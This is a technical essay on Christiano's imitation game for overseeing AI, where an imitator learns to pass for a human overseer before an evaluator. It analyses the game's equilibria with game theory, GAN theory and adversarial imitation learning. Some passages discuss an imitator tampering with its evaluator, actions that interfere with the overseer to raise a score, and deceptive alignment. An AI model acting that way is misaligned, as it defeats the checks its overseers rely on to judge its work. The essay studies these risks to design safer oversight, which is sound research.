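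The demand for data may be a serious obstacle in practice. *Efficient feedback* points out that when there are many possible outputs, feedback on one algorithm's outputs may be of little use for training another, and calls this an especially important challenge for counterfactual oversight. In the imitation game, even the overseer's own action may become outdated, because the overseer chose it to fool an earlier version of the evaluator.

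### Why consequences earn no points

Christiano's main argument for the game's safety is that no player optimises for performance or other consequences in the world. Suppose the imitator is writing a leaflet about a vaccine and could triple its readership by adding an alarming false claim. A system rewarded for readership would gain by adding it. The game doesn't reward the imitator for readership, and the false claim would make the leaflet easier to distinguish from one written by the overseer. The overseer does care about results, and Christiano says that all the optimisation happens in the overseer's decisions about how to do the task. He concludes that a carefully engineered catastrophe is much less likely.

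The pause supports this claim because the system has not yet carried out *x* when the evaluator guesses, so the effects *x* would have in the world cannot change the score. The overseer also chooses *x′* without seeing *x*, so *x* cannot influence that choice. In an approval-directed design, the overseer has to look at a proposed action to rate it, so the action could mislead them.

The imitator also chooses *x* to maximise only its payoff in the current round. If the designer had it maximise its total payoff over many rounds, it might give up a point now for an action that made the overseer easier to copy later.

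Some systems, such as a car in traffic, can't wait an hour while a person considers the next action. A designer could record the situation and play the round later, much as the person's feedback in the basic version of counterfactual oversight may arrive long after the decision. But by then *x* has had its effects, and an action that interfered with the evaluator or changed how the overseer works might improve its own score.

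Christiano's claim also concerns the players' payoffs, which leaves open how the imitator produces its outputs. If the overseer's work includes plans, copying it well may require working out which plans would succeed. An imitator that understood the evaluator as a machine in the world might even look for ways to tamper with it. The generator in an ordinary GAN shows no sign of this, because the discriminator's output affects it only through adjustments to its parameters, but a much more capable imitator might be different. Hubinger and colleagues also argued in 2019 that training could produce deceptive alignment, in which a system has goals of its own and behaves well only as long as this serves them. Cohen and Hutter reject this argument for systems trained to imitate humans, and Christiano's claim about payoffs doesn't settle the disagreement.

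The overseer's AI assistants are another possible weakness. If their designers trained them to achieve results, their advice may reintroduce optimisation for consequences through *x′*, which the imitator learns to copy.

Christiano offers the evaluator as some additional reassurance. The overseer is very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so an evaluator that can recognise a catastrophic action will attribute it to the imitator, and the imitator loses a point. The system can also refuse to carry out any action that the evaluator considers more likely to be the imitator's. (In ordinary use the imitator did produce the action, so this amounts to asking whether it looks like something the overseer would do.)

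All of this requires an evaluator that can recognize the harm. Taylor points out that an evaluator that understands grammar but not content would only train a system to give grammatical answers, whether or not they were correct. Similarly, an evaluator that cannot foresee a disaster would not train the imitator to avoid causing one.

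## What a stable outcome is and what it guarantees

The imitation game reaches a stable outcome when the evaluator, the overseer or the imitator can no longer improve. If the evaluator can no longer improve, the imitator's work must be as acceptable as the overseer's, provided the evaluator would have noticed bad work.

When the evaluator is right more than half the time, the overseer and the imitator both have a reason to change. The game can then be at a true equilibrium only if both are stuck, meaning that neither can gain by changing. The designer therefore gets either a successful copy or an evaluator that keeps winning, and would like to know in advance which it will be.

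### What both players can do

Christiano writes on Arbital that the game can teach the imitator any task that the "intersection" of the overseer and the imitator can do. Roughly, the intersection is an imaginary system with only the abilities the two players share.

The intersection can be much weaker than either player. In Christiano's example, the overseer can move only by walking and the imitator only by crawling. Both can cross a room, but the intersection cannot move at all, because the two players share no way of moving.

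The formal definition depends on the evaluator. Suppose the evaluator sorts all the ways of achieving a task into a set H, which it attributes to the human, and a set A, which it attributes to the AI. The intersection can achieve the task if the evaluator cannot learn any sorting that meets both of these conditions:

- The overseer cannot learn to achieve the task by a way in A.
- The imitator cannot learn to achieve the task by a way in H.

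A sorting that meets both conditions is a winning rule for the evaluator. With it, the evaluator recognises the overseer however they do the task, and recognises the imitator whenever the imitator succeeds. In the walking and crawling example, the evaluator puts walking in H and crawling in A, and neither player can avoid being recognised.

If the human in the block-stacking robot example can stack slowly as well as fast, the evaluator has to break one of the conditions. Putting slow stacking in H lets the robot succeed by a way in H, and putting it in A lets the human succeed by a way in A. The intersection can therefore stack blocks. If the task required a tower within five seconds, slow stacking would no longer count as success, and the intersection could not do the task.

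A less observant evaluator makes the intersection larger. If it sees only a photograph of the far side of the room, it cannot tell who walked and who crawled, so the intersection now includes crossing the room. The evaluator must still notice when someone fails to arrive. Ideally, it would detect differences in quality but not harmless differences in method, though its payoff gives it no incentive to ignore a difference that helps it win.

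### The argument line by line

Suppose the game has reached a stable outcome and the imitator always fails at the task. Christiano uses this failure to draw a conclusion about the intersection, and each step of the argument relies on an assumption.

1. The overseer succeeds at the task. This assumes that the overseer never gives up quality in order to look like the imitator.
2. The evaluator can therefore tell the players apart. This assumes that it can learn the difference between success and failure.
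3. The evaluator's rule sorts the ways of succeeding into H and A. This assumes that it judges each output separately, so that each way of succeeding has a fixed label.
4. The overseer cannot succeed by any way in A, since otherwise they would switch to it. This assumes that the overseer understands the rule and can search for a way around it.
5. The imitator cannot succeed by any way in H, since otherwise it would switch too. This assumes that training would find such a way if the imitator could learn it.
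6. The sorting meets both conditions in the definition, so the intersection cannot achieve the task.

Equivalently, if the intersection can achieve the task, the game cannot reach a stable outcome in which the imitator always fails. The argument also assumes that the game reaches a stable outcome.

Christiano thinks this is, in one sense, the best result we should hope for. If the intersection cannot learn a task, it seems fair to say that the imitator cannot do it in a human-like way. The imitator may have many other abilities, which he wants to reach by bootstrapping, where the overseer uses earlier AI systems to do the task in new ways. He is less sure how often that would work here than for approval-directed systems.

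The third assumption concerns how the evaluator compares outputs. In training, it classifies outputs as the overseer's or the imitator's, apparently labelling each one separately. In the checks on a deployed system, it receives two outputs together and predicts which is whose. This difference matters a great deal, for reasons that depend on the kind of equilibrium the players reach.

### Teams that cannot coordinate

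A Nash equilibrium guarantees only that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The overseer and the imitator may need to change together to do better, because accommodation is useless if the imitator doesn't follow.

The pennies game has the same difficulty. Both teammates must match their opponent to win, and tossing separate coins instead of a shared one cuts the chance of winning they can guarantee from 1/2 to 1/4. Suppose the teammates show heads independently with probabilities *p* and *q*. They win with probability *pq* against heads and (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) against tails. The product of these two probabilities is *p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*), which is never more than 1/16, so at least one of them is 1/4 or less. An opponent who knows *p* and *q* can choose whichever side gives the teammates the smaller chance of winning.

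The standard concept for such games is the team-maxmin equilibrium, from von Stengel and Koller's *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (1997). Each team member randomises over its own actions, without a shared source of randomness, to maximise the payoff the team can guarantee. Orzech and Rinard summarise the known properties of this equilibrium in *Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games* (2023). The adversary always has a reply that forms a Nash equilibrium with the team's strategies, no other Nash equilibrium is better for the team, and all team-maxmin equilibria give the team the same payoff.

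Von Stengel and Koller's theory covers games with finitely many actions, but a robot's movements vary continuously. *On the team-maxmin equilibria* (Iimura, 2024) extends the existence result to some infinite games, under conditions on the strategy sets and the payoff.

The designer of an imitation game should aim for the team-maxmin equilibrium, since the overseer and the imitator are the team. But the players won't necessarily reach it, just as the team in the pennies game can get stuck at an outcome where it wins nothing.

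How much a team loses without a shared coin depends on the game. Basilico and colleagues measured the loss in randomly generated games, 100 of each size. In games with two teammates and one adversary, the team's payoff with a shared coin was about 1.15 times its payoff without one as the number of actions grew. The true ratio may be lower, because their solver sometimes found only a lower bound on what independent teammates could achieve. The worst possible ratio with 150 actions per player is 150.

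Orzech and Rinard found a smaller worst case in games where a team crosses a road network while interceptors, who cannot close roads, raise the cost of some of them. With two travellers, one interceptor and *m* separate routes of equal length, their formula gives a ratio of 2 − 1/*m*, so sharing a coin never halves the cost.

These averages are only weak evidence about the imitation game, because payoffs in a random game don't usually depend on teammates making matching choices. When an evaluator compares two outputs, the team may need to make matching choices, as in the pennies game.

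### Does it matter who moves first?

Christiano's claim that either side can move first fails in the pennies game. *The Duality Gap for Two-Team Zero-Sum Games* (Schulman and Vazirani, 2017) uses the term "duality gap" for the advantage of committing last, and shows that this gap can be positive whenever each team has two or more members who randomise independently.

The imitation game might still be an exception. Christiano gives no proof for the three-player version, so the argument below is a new derivation from the rules, not a published result. It assumes finitely many possible outputs and treats the overseer as a player who shares the imitator's payoff but may choose only acceptable ways of doing the task.

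Suppose first that the evaluator labels each output separately. Its accuracy is then

½ × (chance that it labels the overseer's output "human") + ½ × (chance that it labels the imitator's output "machine").

The overseer affects only the first term, and the imitator only the second. If each does the best they can alone, the team does as well as it can, and sharing a source of randomness does not help them. The two teammates therefore behave like one player, and by von Neumann's minimax theorem it makes no difference which side commits first. This holds even if the evaluator can learn only certain rules, as long as it can randomise among them.

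In the next version of the game, the overseer and the imitator have a shared method, an acceptable way of working that both can use. The team can hold the evaluator to 50 per cent by always using it, and the evaluator can secure 50 per cent by tossing a coin, so the value of the game is 50 per cent. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) confirms that all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game share one value, so every equilibrium of this version leaves the evaluator at 50 per cent.

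If the evaluator can also learn any rule whatsoever, we get a stronger guarantee than Christiano's. Suppose the imitator let the pile fall more often than the overseer did. The evaluator could label every fallen pile "machine", toss a coin for everything else and beat 50 per cent. This would contradict the previous result, so at equilibrium the imitator must produce each kind of output exactly as often as the overseer does. An overseer who never fails gets an imitator that never fails. (An overseer whose slow towers fell 5 per cent of the time would get an imitator whose towers fell just as often.)

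When the evaluator compares two outputs and guesses which is whose, its accuracy no longer splits into two terms. If there is a shared method, the order still doesn't matter, because the team can hold the evaluator to 50 per cent and the evaluator can get 50 per cent by tossing a coin. The order also doesn't matter if there is no shared method and the evaluator can learn any rule, because it then guesses correctly every time.

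The remaining case, limited evaluators and players with no method fully in common, is realistic. For example, suppose the overseer and the imitator each write a document. Each has time to disguise either their vocabulary or their layout, but not both, and the evaluator has time to check only one of the two. The evaluator has to guess only if both authors disguised the feature it checks. Otherwise it recognises at least one author and so knows who wrote each document.

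| How the players commit | Evaluator's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Overseer and imitator first, with separate coins | 87.5% |
| Overseer and imitator first, with a shared coin | 75% |
| Evaluator first, then overseer and imitator | 75% |
| Imitator first, then evaluator, then overseer | 87.5% |
| Any order, if the evaluator labels a single document at a time | 75% |

When the authors flip separate coins, they both disguise the checked feature in only a quarter of the rounds. The evaluator is right in half of those rounds and in all of the others, so its accuracy is 87.5 per cent. If the evaluator commits first to checking each feature half the time, the authors can both disguise their vocabulary. They then both disguise the checked feature in half of the rounds, and the evaluator's accuracy falls to 75 per cent.

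The fourth row resembles the checks on a deployed system, where the imitator has already acted before the overseer starts to study the evaluator. The overseer's late move doesn't help in this example, because the evaluator can adjust to the imitator's fixed choice. To reach 75 per cent, the imitator also has to move after the evaluator commits, or share a coin flip with the overseer.

Schulman and Vazirani also found that the order of individual players can matter, not just the order of teams. In one of their games, which resembles matching pennies between two teams, the order of the first three players decisively affects the outcome. Christiano's claim therefore holds when the evaluator labels single outputs or when the players share a method, but it can fail when a limited evaluator compares pairs.

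### A bad equilibrium in the block-stacking game

Paired comparison has a more serious problem even when there is a shared method and the evaluator can learn any rule. In the block-stacking game, the human can stack fast or slowly and always succeeds. The robot can stack slowly or let the pile fall.

The evaluator's best rule is to attribute a fast tower to the human, because only the human can build one, and a fallen pile to the robot, because the human in this example never drops the blocks. If both towers are slow, the evaluator tosses a coin. No other rule does better against any combination of choices, and this one gives the following accuracies.

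| | Robot lets the pile fall | Robot stacks slowly |
|---|---|---|
| **Human stacks fast** | 100% | 100% |
| **Human stacks slowly** | 100% | 50% |

The designer wants the bottom-right cell, where both players stack slowly, but the top-left cell is also a Nash equilibrium. If only the robot switches to slow stacking, the evaluator sees a fast tower beside a slow one and can still tell which is the human's. The same is true if only the human switches, because the evaluator then sees a slow tower beside a fallen pile. The evaluator is already right every time, so it has no reason to change either. In this equilibrium, the robot fails to imitate the human even though both can stack slowly in the same way.

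This is possible because the third step of Christiano's argument no longer holds. The evaluator labels slow stacking "human" when it is shown beside a fallen pile and "machine" when it is shown beside a fast tower. An evaluator that labels outputs one at a time cannot make its label depend on a second output. If it labels slow stacking "human", the robot gains by stacking slowly, and if it labels it "machine", the human does. If it picks the label at random, both gain.

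In the bad equilibrium, neither player gains or loses by switching to slow stacking alone, so a little experimenting can lead both players out of it. Suppose the human stacks slowly in one round out of a hundred. If the robot always stacked slowly, both towers would be built slowly in that round, and the robot would fool the evaluator half the time. It would win one round in 200, which is better than never winning.

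A learner may need a great many rounds to notice such a small advantage, and a person has to supply the demonstrations. The human can speed up the robot's learning by stacking slowly every time, since the robot then wins half its rounds by doing the same. But at first the human sees no sign that this is working, because the robot still drops its blocks and the evaluator is still right every time. A reasonable person might conclude that accommodation doesn't work and go back to stacking fast.

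The trap gets stronger if the overseer dislikes working slowly. Even a slight dislike turns the overseer's indifference into a preference for fast stacking as long as the robot drops its blocks. Zhang (2026), in *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities*, studies the wider problem of teammates who face a common adversary but have different payoffs. In one example, analysts who replace the teammates' payoffs with the team's average predict that both will cooperate and receive 6. But each teammate would get 7 by defecting alone, and if both defect they get 0. Zhang proves that the loss from ignoring such differences has no upper limit.

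In Christiano's description, the overseer's duty to do the task well rules out some strategies but doesn't compete with the aim of passing for the imitator. It is then reasonable to treat the two as a team with a single payoff. But real overseers also get tired or bored, and their wish to avoid this does compete with that aim.

### Graded scores

The designer can remove the trap by changing the evaluator's reward. The evaluator scores each output from 0 to 1 for how human it looks, and its reward is the overseer's score minus the imitator's. The imitator's reward is the negative of this difference, and the overseer tries to make the difference small.

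Let a fast tower score 1, a slow tower 0.5 and a fallen pile 0. In the bad equilibrium, the two scores differ by 1. If either the robot or the human alone switches to slow stacking, the difference falls to 0.5, so both now have a reason to switch. Once both stack slowly, the difference is 0. Changing the score for a slow tower doesn't make the bad equilibrium stable. A score of 1 gives the robot a strong reason to switch and the human none, and a score of 0 does the reverse.

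The evaluator's reward has to depend on the size of the difference between scores. If the evaluator used the same scores but earned one point for giving the overseer the higher score and lost one otherwise, the trap would return, because a fast tower would still beat a slow one and a slow one would beat a fallen pile.

These graded payoffs make the paired game mathematically equivalent to the game with single labels. If we read each score as the chance that the evaluator labels the output "human", the difference between the scores is twice the evaluator's accuracy minus one. The result for single labels therefore applies here too, and with a shared method the evaluator is 50 per cent accurate at every equilibrium. The designer can still show the evaluator both outputs in the same round, but the score for one output must not depend on the other.

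### When the players share no method

If the intersection is empty, so that the overseer and the imitator share no acceptable method, the imitator may learn nothing useful. Suppose a customer needs the tower within five seconds and the robot needs ten. The human has to stack fast, and an evaluator that can learn any rule can tell the robot from the human every time. A slow tower and a fallen pile then earn the robot the same payoff, so the game doesn't reward the robot for getting as close as it can, even though a slow tower might be worth much more to the customer than no tower.

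The robot also has no incentive to avoid harm once the evaluator is certain that the robot produced an output, because its payoff cannot fall any further if the output is dangerous. Christiano suggests refusing any action that the evaluator attributes to the robot, which would prevent the harm but also block every other action the robot could take.

In practice, an unfinished evaluator may reward partial progress. For a while, it might fail to distinguish a ten-second tower from a three-second one, which would give the robot an incentive to learn slow stacking. As the evaluator improves, this incentive disappears, and nothing prevents the robot from gradually going back to dropping blocks.

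The overseer may also be able to enlarge the intersection. They could persuade the customer to wait, or use AI assistants to learn a new way of working. We cannot tell from the equilibrium whether such a way exists, because an evaluator that keeps winning looks the same whether the players have nothing in common or have not found what they have in common.

### When learning finds only small improvements

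A shared method guarantees success only if the players can find it. Most machine-learning systems improve in small steps, so they may stop at a point where no small change helps.

The bad equilibrium with paired comparisons is a point of this kind. If the human stacks slowly with probability *h* and the robot with probability *a*, the evaluator's best accuracy is 1 − *ha*/2. When both probabilities are zero, slightly increasing only one of them leaves this accuracy unchanged, so a gradient method, which follows the slope of the payoff, has no slope to follow.

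*Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2023) studies team games with a single adversary. It shows that if a team strategy is stationary, which roughly means that no small change to it improves the team's worst case, then the adversary has a reply that completes a Nash equilibrium. This makes finding some Nash equilibrium easier than finding the team-maxmin equilibrium, and the paper gives a gradient-based algorithm that finds one. But the algorithm doesn't guarantee that the equilibrium it finds is good for the team.

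Finding the team's best equilibrium is much harder. Hollender, Maystre and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Complexity of Two-Team Polymatrix Games with Independent Adversaries*, note that earlier work proved the problem FNP-hard, even to approximate, so nobody expects a fast general algorithm. They show that finding an approximate Nash equilibrium to high precision is probably intractable when a team faces several independent adversaries, even if each player's payoff is the sum of payoffs from separate games with each of the others. They leave the case of one adversary open.

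The game with single labels avoids this difficulty because the overseer and the imitator have no payoff that depends on both of their choices. It belongs to a class that Cai, Candogan and colleagues study in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, where linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds an equilibrium efficiently relative to the number of available actions. But there are far too many possible two-page documents for anyone to write out the game, so the players would still have to learn by trial and error.

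The strategies teammates start with can also affect what the team is guaranteed. Basilico and colleagues analysed a procedure that repeatedly improves one teammate's strategy while the others stay fixed. If every teammate starts with a single action, the procedure can end with the team guaranteed nothing. If they instead start by choosing among their actions with equal probability, two teammates with two actions each always secure at least a quarter of the team-maxmin payoff. For the imitation game, this suggests that the overseer should demonstrate several acceptable methods from the beginning, rather than wait until the imitator makes the overseer's usual method unsuitable.

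Learning may also fail to settle. In *Towards convergence to Nash equilibria in two-team zero-sum games*, Kalogiannis, Panageas and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2021) constructed games between two teams of two in which four standard learning methods fail to converge to the equilibrium even when they start close to it. They proved that adding a feedback term, which holds the players near a slowly moving estimate of the equilibrium, restores convergence under some conditions. In their examples, the players must randomise at equilibrium. Learning should converge more easily in an imitation game with one evaluator and one obvious shared method, though a limited evaluator can force the players to randomise, as in the example with the disguised documents.

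Christiano partly allows for weak learners by defining the intersection in terms of what each player can "learn" to do. If the robot could stack slowly but never learns to in training, slow stacking is not in the intersection. This might happen if the robot has to build hundreds of partial towers before its first complete one, because an evaluator that correctly attributes them all to the robot gives it no incentive to continue. Defining the intersection this way keeps the argument valid but makes the guarantee harder to use, since the designer may have to run the training to find out what the guarantee covers.

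## How the game extends GANs and adversarial imitation

GANs have two of the three players in meeting halfway, the imitator and the evaluator, and use fixed data in place of the third, the overseer. Most of what researchers know about training an imitator against an evaluator therefore comes from GANs.

### The GAN objective, term by term

Goodfellow and colleagues define a GAN by a single quantity, which the discriminator tries to raise and the generator tries to lower:

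*V* = E[log *D*(*x*)] + E[log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*)))]

E stands for an average, and the logarithms are natural. Each symbol has a counterpart in the imitation game.

| In the GAN | In meeting halfway |
|---|---|
| *x*, a real sample | A piece of the overseer's (Hugh's) work |
| *z*, random noise | The request, plus any randomness the imitator uses |
| *G*(*z*), a generated sample | The imitator's (Arthur's) work |
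| *D*, the discriminator's output | The evaluator's (Eva's) estimate of the probability that the overseer did the work |
| log *D*(*x*) | The evaluator's score for recognising the overseer |
| log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*))) | The evaluator's score for recognising the imitator |

An evaluator that is 90 per cent sure of the right author scores log 0.9, or −0.11, while one that is 90 per cent sure of the wrong author scores log 0.1, or −2.30. Christiano's evaluator wins or loses a point, but here the evaluator gets its best expected score by being exactly as confident as the evidence justifies.

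To find the best discriminator, take one possible output and suppose that the overseer produces it with probability *h* and the imitator with probability *g*. This output contributes *h* log *D* + *g* log(1 − *D*) to *V*. The slope with respect to *D* is *h*/*D* − *g*/(1 − *D*), which is zero when

*D* = *h*/(*h* + *g*).

If the overseer opens 30 per cent of documents with a question and the imitator 10 per cent, the evaluator should be 75 per cent sure that such a document is the overseer's. *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs* (2018) confirms that the best discriminator, which assigns such probabilities, is unique.

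Now put this *D* back into *V*. The fraction *h*/(*h* + *g*) is half of *h*/*m*, where *m* is the average of *h* and *g*, and the same goes for *g*. The two halves contribute −log 2 each. What remains is the KL divergence from each player's distribution to the average of the two, and these add up to twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence. So against the best evaluator,

*V* = −log 4 + 2 × JSD.

The divergence lies between 0 and log 2, so *V* lies between −1.39 and 0. Only a perfect copy reaches −1.39. The values below, for the block-stacking robot, show what this objective rewards. They assume that the evaluator has fully adapted, and the robot's objective is to minimize them.

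| Human | Robot | *V* |
|---|---|---|
| Stacks fast, drops 5% | Always drops the blocks | −0.20 |
| Stacks fast, drops 5% | Always stacks slowly | 0 |
| Always stacks slowly | Always drops the blocks | 0 |
| Always stacks slowly | Always stacks slowly | −1.39 |

A GAN would train this robot to drop the blocks if the human stacks fast, and to stack slowly if the human stacks slowly.

### A data source that can move

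In a GAN, the discriminator affects both terms of *V* and the generator affects only the second, but neither can change the real data in the first. In meeting halfway, the overseer can. Let *S* be the set of ways of working that meet the overseer's standard, and *L* the set that the imitator can learn. With the GAN's scoring, the overseer and the imitator together look for

the smallest value of −log 4 + 2 × JSD(*h*, *g*), with *h* in *S* and *g* in *L*.

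The formula follows from Christiano's rules, though he does not write the game this way. An ordinary GAN is the special case in which *S* contains a single distribution. The rest of the mathematics is unchanged, so it is easy to see which results about GANs carry over.

In the original proof, the best discriminator has no defined value for outputs that neither player produces, and this matters more with three players. If the human always stacks fast and the robot always drops the blocks, the evaluator has not been trained on slow towers, so its output for them depends on how its network extrapolates. The robot gains by trying a slow tower if the evaluator gives it a probability of one half. But if the evaluator retrains fully before the human has also moved, it learns that slow towers come from the robot, and the gain disappears. The human and the robot therefore both need time to respond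 to the same version of the evaluator.

GAN training leaves such time for a different reason. Training the discriminator to completion at every step would take too much computation, and with limited data the discriminator would overfit. Goodfellow and colleagues instead alternate one or more discriminator updates with one generator update, and used one of each in their experiments.

Their convergence proof assumes an idealized procedure in which the discriminator reaches its optimum each time and the generator's distribution then improves slightly. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) restates the result in these terms. The proof relies on convexity in the space of distributions. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* points out that it does not apply to real networks, because training adjusts their parameters and *V* is not convex in the parameters. A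 human overseer departs further from the proof's assumptions, because a person who decides to leave the star alone changes the data all at once.

### Apprenticeship learning and GAIL

Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng described a related two-player game in 2004, ten years before GANs, under the name apprenticeship learning. The designer chooses measurable features of behaviour, such as a car's lane and speed, and records the expert's average on each, and then two procedures take turns.

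1. The evaluator picks a weight for each feature so that the weighted sum separates the expert as widely as possible from every policy the learner has tried so far.
2. The learner treats this weighted sum as a reward and finds the policy that earns the most of it.

They stop when no weights separate the expert from the learner's policies by more than a small margin. At that point some mixture of those policies has nearly the same averages as the expert.

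Suppose an expert drives in the left lane 60 per cent of the time and the learner's first policy always keeps left. The evaluator puts a negative weight on the left lane, so the learner's next policy always keeps right. No weighting of the lanes can now score the expert above both policies. The learner can match the expert's average by using the first policy for 60 per cent of its trips and the second for the rest.

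Abbeel and Ng call the weighted sum a reward function, though it need not be what the expert cares about. If the true reward is some weighted sum of the same features, a learner that matches the expert's feature averages earns as much reward as the expert does, and the designer never has to find out which weighted sum it is. But Christiano notes that the learner also copies every quirk that the features can measure.

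In the example, the evaluator also misses that the expert changes lanes during a trip and the learner never does, because their averages agree. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, uses a neural network as the evaluator instead of a weighted sum of chosen features. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes GAIL as an extension of GANs to sequences of decisions, in which a policy learns to match an expert's trajectories by fooling a discriminator. The learner acts for itself during training, so its score reflects the drift that harms behaviour cloning.

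In both methods, the expert is a set of recordings. If the learner cannot do what they show, it can only look for the closest thing it can do.

### Why replying to the latest strategy leads in circles

Abbeel and Ng's evaluator has to beat every earlier policy, not just the latest one. In the lane example, an evaluator that only had to beat the car that keeps right would reward keeping left again. The routes in the video game led to the same kind of cycle.

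Players can also circle without settling when they make smaller adjustments than in these examples. Suppose the overseer uses the bridge in half of all games and the imitator starts at 70 per cent. The evaluator has a weight for how strongly it treats the bridge as a sign of a machine, and its payoff is this weight times the imitator's excess use of the bridge. At each step, each player moves by half the slope of its own payoff.

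| Step | Imitator's use of the bridge | Evaluator's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 65% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 55% | 0.28 |
| 4 | 41% | 0.30 |
| 5 | 26% | 0.26 |
| 6 | 13% | 0.14 |

The imitator passes the right answer, 50 per cent, between steps 3 and 4, but the evaluator's weight is then near its peak and keeps pushing it in the same direction. After six steps, the imitator is further from 50 per cent than when it started. The players' combined distance from equilibrium grows by about 12 per cent at each step. Smaller steps slow this growth but don't stop it.

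Training against the whole history helps because the imitator's average strategy over a full circle is much closer to 50 per cent than most of its individual strategies.

Oliehoek and colleagues observe a related fault in GANs, where a discriminator learns to recognise some kind of fake and then loses that ability once the generator stops producing it. Their remedy, Parallel Nash Memory, keeps a list of past generators and discriminators. The algorithm computes the equilibrium mixture for the small game among the listed networks, then trains a new network for each side against the other side's mixture. It adds the new networks to the list if they beat the mixtures and otherwise stops. At that point, neither side can find an improvement with the computing power it has, which is a weaker condition than a Nash equilibrium. In the experiments, the resulting mixtures showed less mode collapse,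 in which a generator reproduces only part of the variety in the data, and were harder for opponents to exploit.

The evaluator should keep the imitator's old outputs in its pool, because the imitator might return to them. But the human overseer's old demonstrations can keep a behavior in the pooled target after the overseer has abandoned it. If 10 of the first 100 recorded games include the star, the target still contains something the imitator cannot do, even though the overseer stopped collecting stars long ago. The overseer can safely delete those games only if they have given up the star for good, since otherwise the evaluator might have to learn about stars again.

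### Keeping the two networks evenly matched

A discriminator can also be too good for the generator to learn from. Early in training, the generator's fakes are poor, and the discriminator rejects them so confidently that small improvements barely change the result. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore train the generator to raise log *D* instead of lowering log(1 − *D*).

A discriminator network typically computes a raw score and converts it into a probability. When that probability is 0.01, a small rise in the raw score changes log(1 − *D*) by 0.01 times the rise and log *D* by 0.99 times the rise. Switching to log *D* therefore makes the generator's signal 99 times stronger, and the game keeps the same fixed point. The two payoffs no longer add up to zero, so Oliehoek and colleagues also adjust the discriminator's payoff to keep the game zero-sum.

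A generator that trains too long against an outdated discriminator causes the opposite problem. It learns to map almost every *z* to one output that the discriminator classifies as real, a failure that the original paper calls "the Helvetica scenario".

Parity between the generator and the discriminator is harder to maintain with text. A language model chooses one word at a time, and the discriminator cannot pass a gradient back through those choices, so the generator learns only from the scores of complete answers, usually by comparing several attempts at the same request. If an overconfident discriminator gives all the attempts nearly the same low score, the generator can learn very little from the comparison.

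### GANs with no equilibrium

A GAN may have no Nash equilibrium even when its two networks are evenly matched. *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) begins with the favourable case, in which the target is realizable, meaning that some available generator reproduces the data distribution exactly. A Nash equilibrium then exists in which the generator produces that distribution and the discriminator gives every sample the same score. The discriminator cannot tell real samples from generated ones, and the generator cannot improve against a constant score.

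Their main theorem covers a case where the target is not realizable. The data follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation greater than 1 in every direction. The generator takes standard normal noise, applies a linear map that cannot stretch it, and may shift the result by any amount. Its output is therefore always narrower than the data. Under these conditions, several kinds of GAN have no Nash equilibrium, including two Wasserstein GANs, which replace the Jensen-Shannon divergence with a Wasserstein distance.

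| Kind of GAN | Further conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *f*-GANs, a family that includes the original GAN | Unrestricted discriminator; noise and data have the same number of dimensions; *t*²*f*″(*t*) never decreases, which holds for the original GAN | No Nash equilibrium |
| Second-order Wasserstein GAN | Discriminator restricted only as the distance requires | No Nash equilibrium, and no local one if the discriminator is quadratic |
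| First-order Wasserstein GAN | One-dimensional data and noise; the discriminator's slope is at most 1 | No Nash equilibrium |

The reason is easiest to see in one dimension with σ = 2. The generator's best output is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, so samples far from the centre come mostly from the real data. The best discriminator gives a sample at 0 a 33 per cent chance of being real and a sample at 3 a 94 per cent chance. Against this discriminator, the generator gains by shifting its whole output towards 3. The discriminator then learns to rate samples on that side as less likely to be real, and the generator moves again.

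A Nash equilibrium can still exist when the target is unrealizable. Farnia and Ozdaglar also consider data with a standard deviation below 1 and a generator that cannot reduce its noise, so its output is too wide. For both Wasserstein GANs, the generator's best distribution then forms a Nash equilibrium. The discriminator gives its highest score at the centre, so the generator cannot gain by moving its output away from there.

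The theorem is also about pure strategies, where the generator commits to one setting of its parameters. If the generator in the example with σ = 2 draws its shift at random from a normal distribution with variance 3, its output has variance 1 + 3 = 4 and matches the data exactly, so randomising makes the target realizable. Randomising doesn't help when the generator's output is already too wide, because random shifts only widen it further. It also doesn't help the block-stacking robot, because no mixture of slow towers and fallen piles contains a fast tower.

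Farnia and Ozdaglar then trained three standard kinds of GAN on handwritten digits and on photographs of faces, with 200,000 generator updates each. Next, they froze the discriminator and continued to train the generator for up to 10,000 more updates. At a Nash equilibrium, this further training could not have improved the generator's objective. In all six experiments the objective improved rapidly, while the generated pictures lost all their quality. The networks had therefore not reached an equilibrium, though the experiment does not show whether one existed. This matters for an overseer because an evaluator can train an imitator well and still be a bad target once it stops adapting.

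### Letting the generator move first

The theorem leaves open what a successful GAN converges to, if not a Nash equilibrium. Farnia and Ozdaglar argue that the game is naturally sequential, with the generator as the leader and the discriminator as the follower. A Stackelberg equilibrium is a weaker condition than a Nash equilibrium, because the generator only has to do as well as it can once the discriminator has responded. The generator therefore has no reason to exploit a weakness in the current discriminator that the discriminator's response would remove. In the example with σ = 2, the centred bell curve meets this condition.

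Farnia and Ozdaglar also define a compromise, the proximal equilibrium, which lets the discriminator respond but penalizes it for moving far from its current state. It becomes the Nash equilibrium when the penalty is prohibitive and the sequential solution when there is no penalty. When they repeated the freezing experiment with a small penalty, the objective and the images stayed roughly stable, except in one of the face experiments, where the objective fell a third as much as before. Training with such a penalty also raised the Inception score, an automatic measure of image quality and variety, from 2.52 to 4.23 for one network and from 4.16 to 4.56 for a smaller version.

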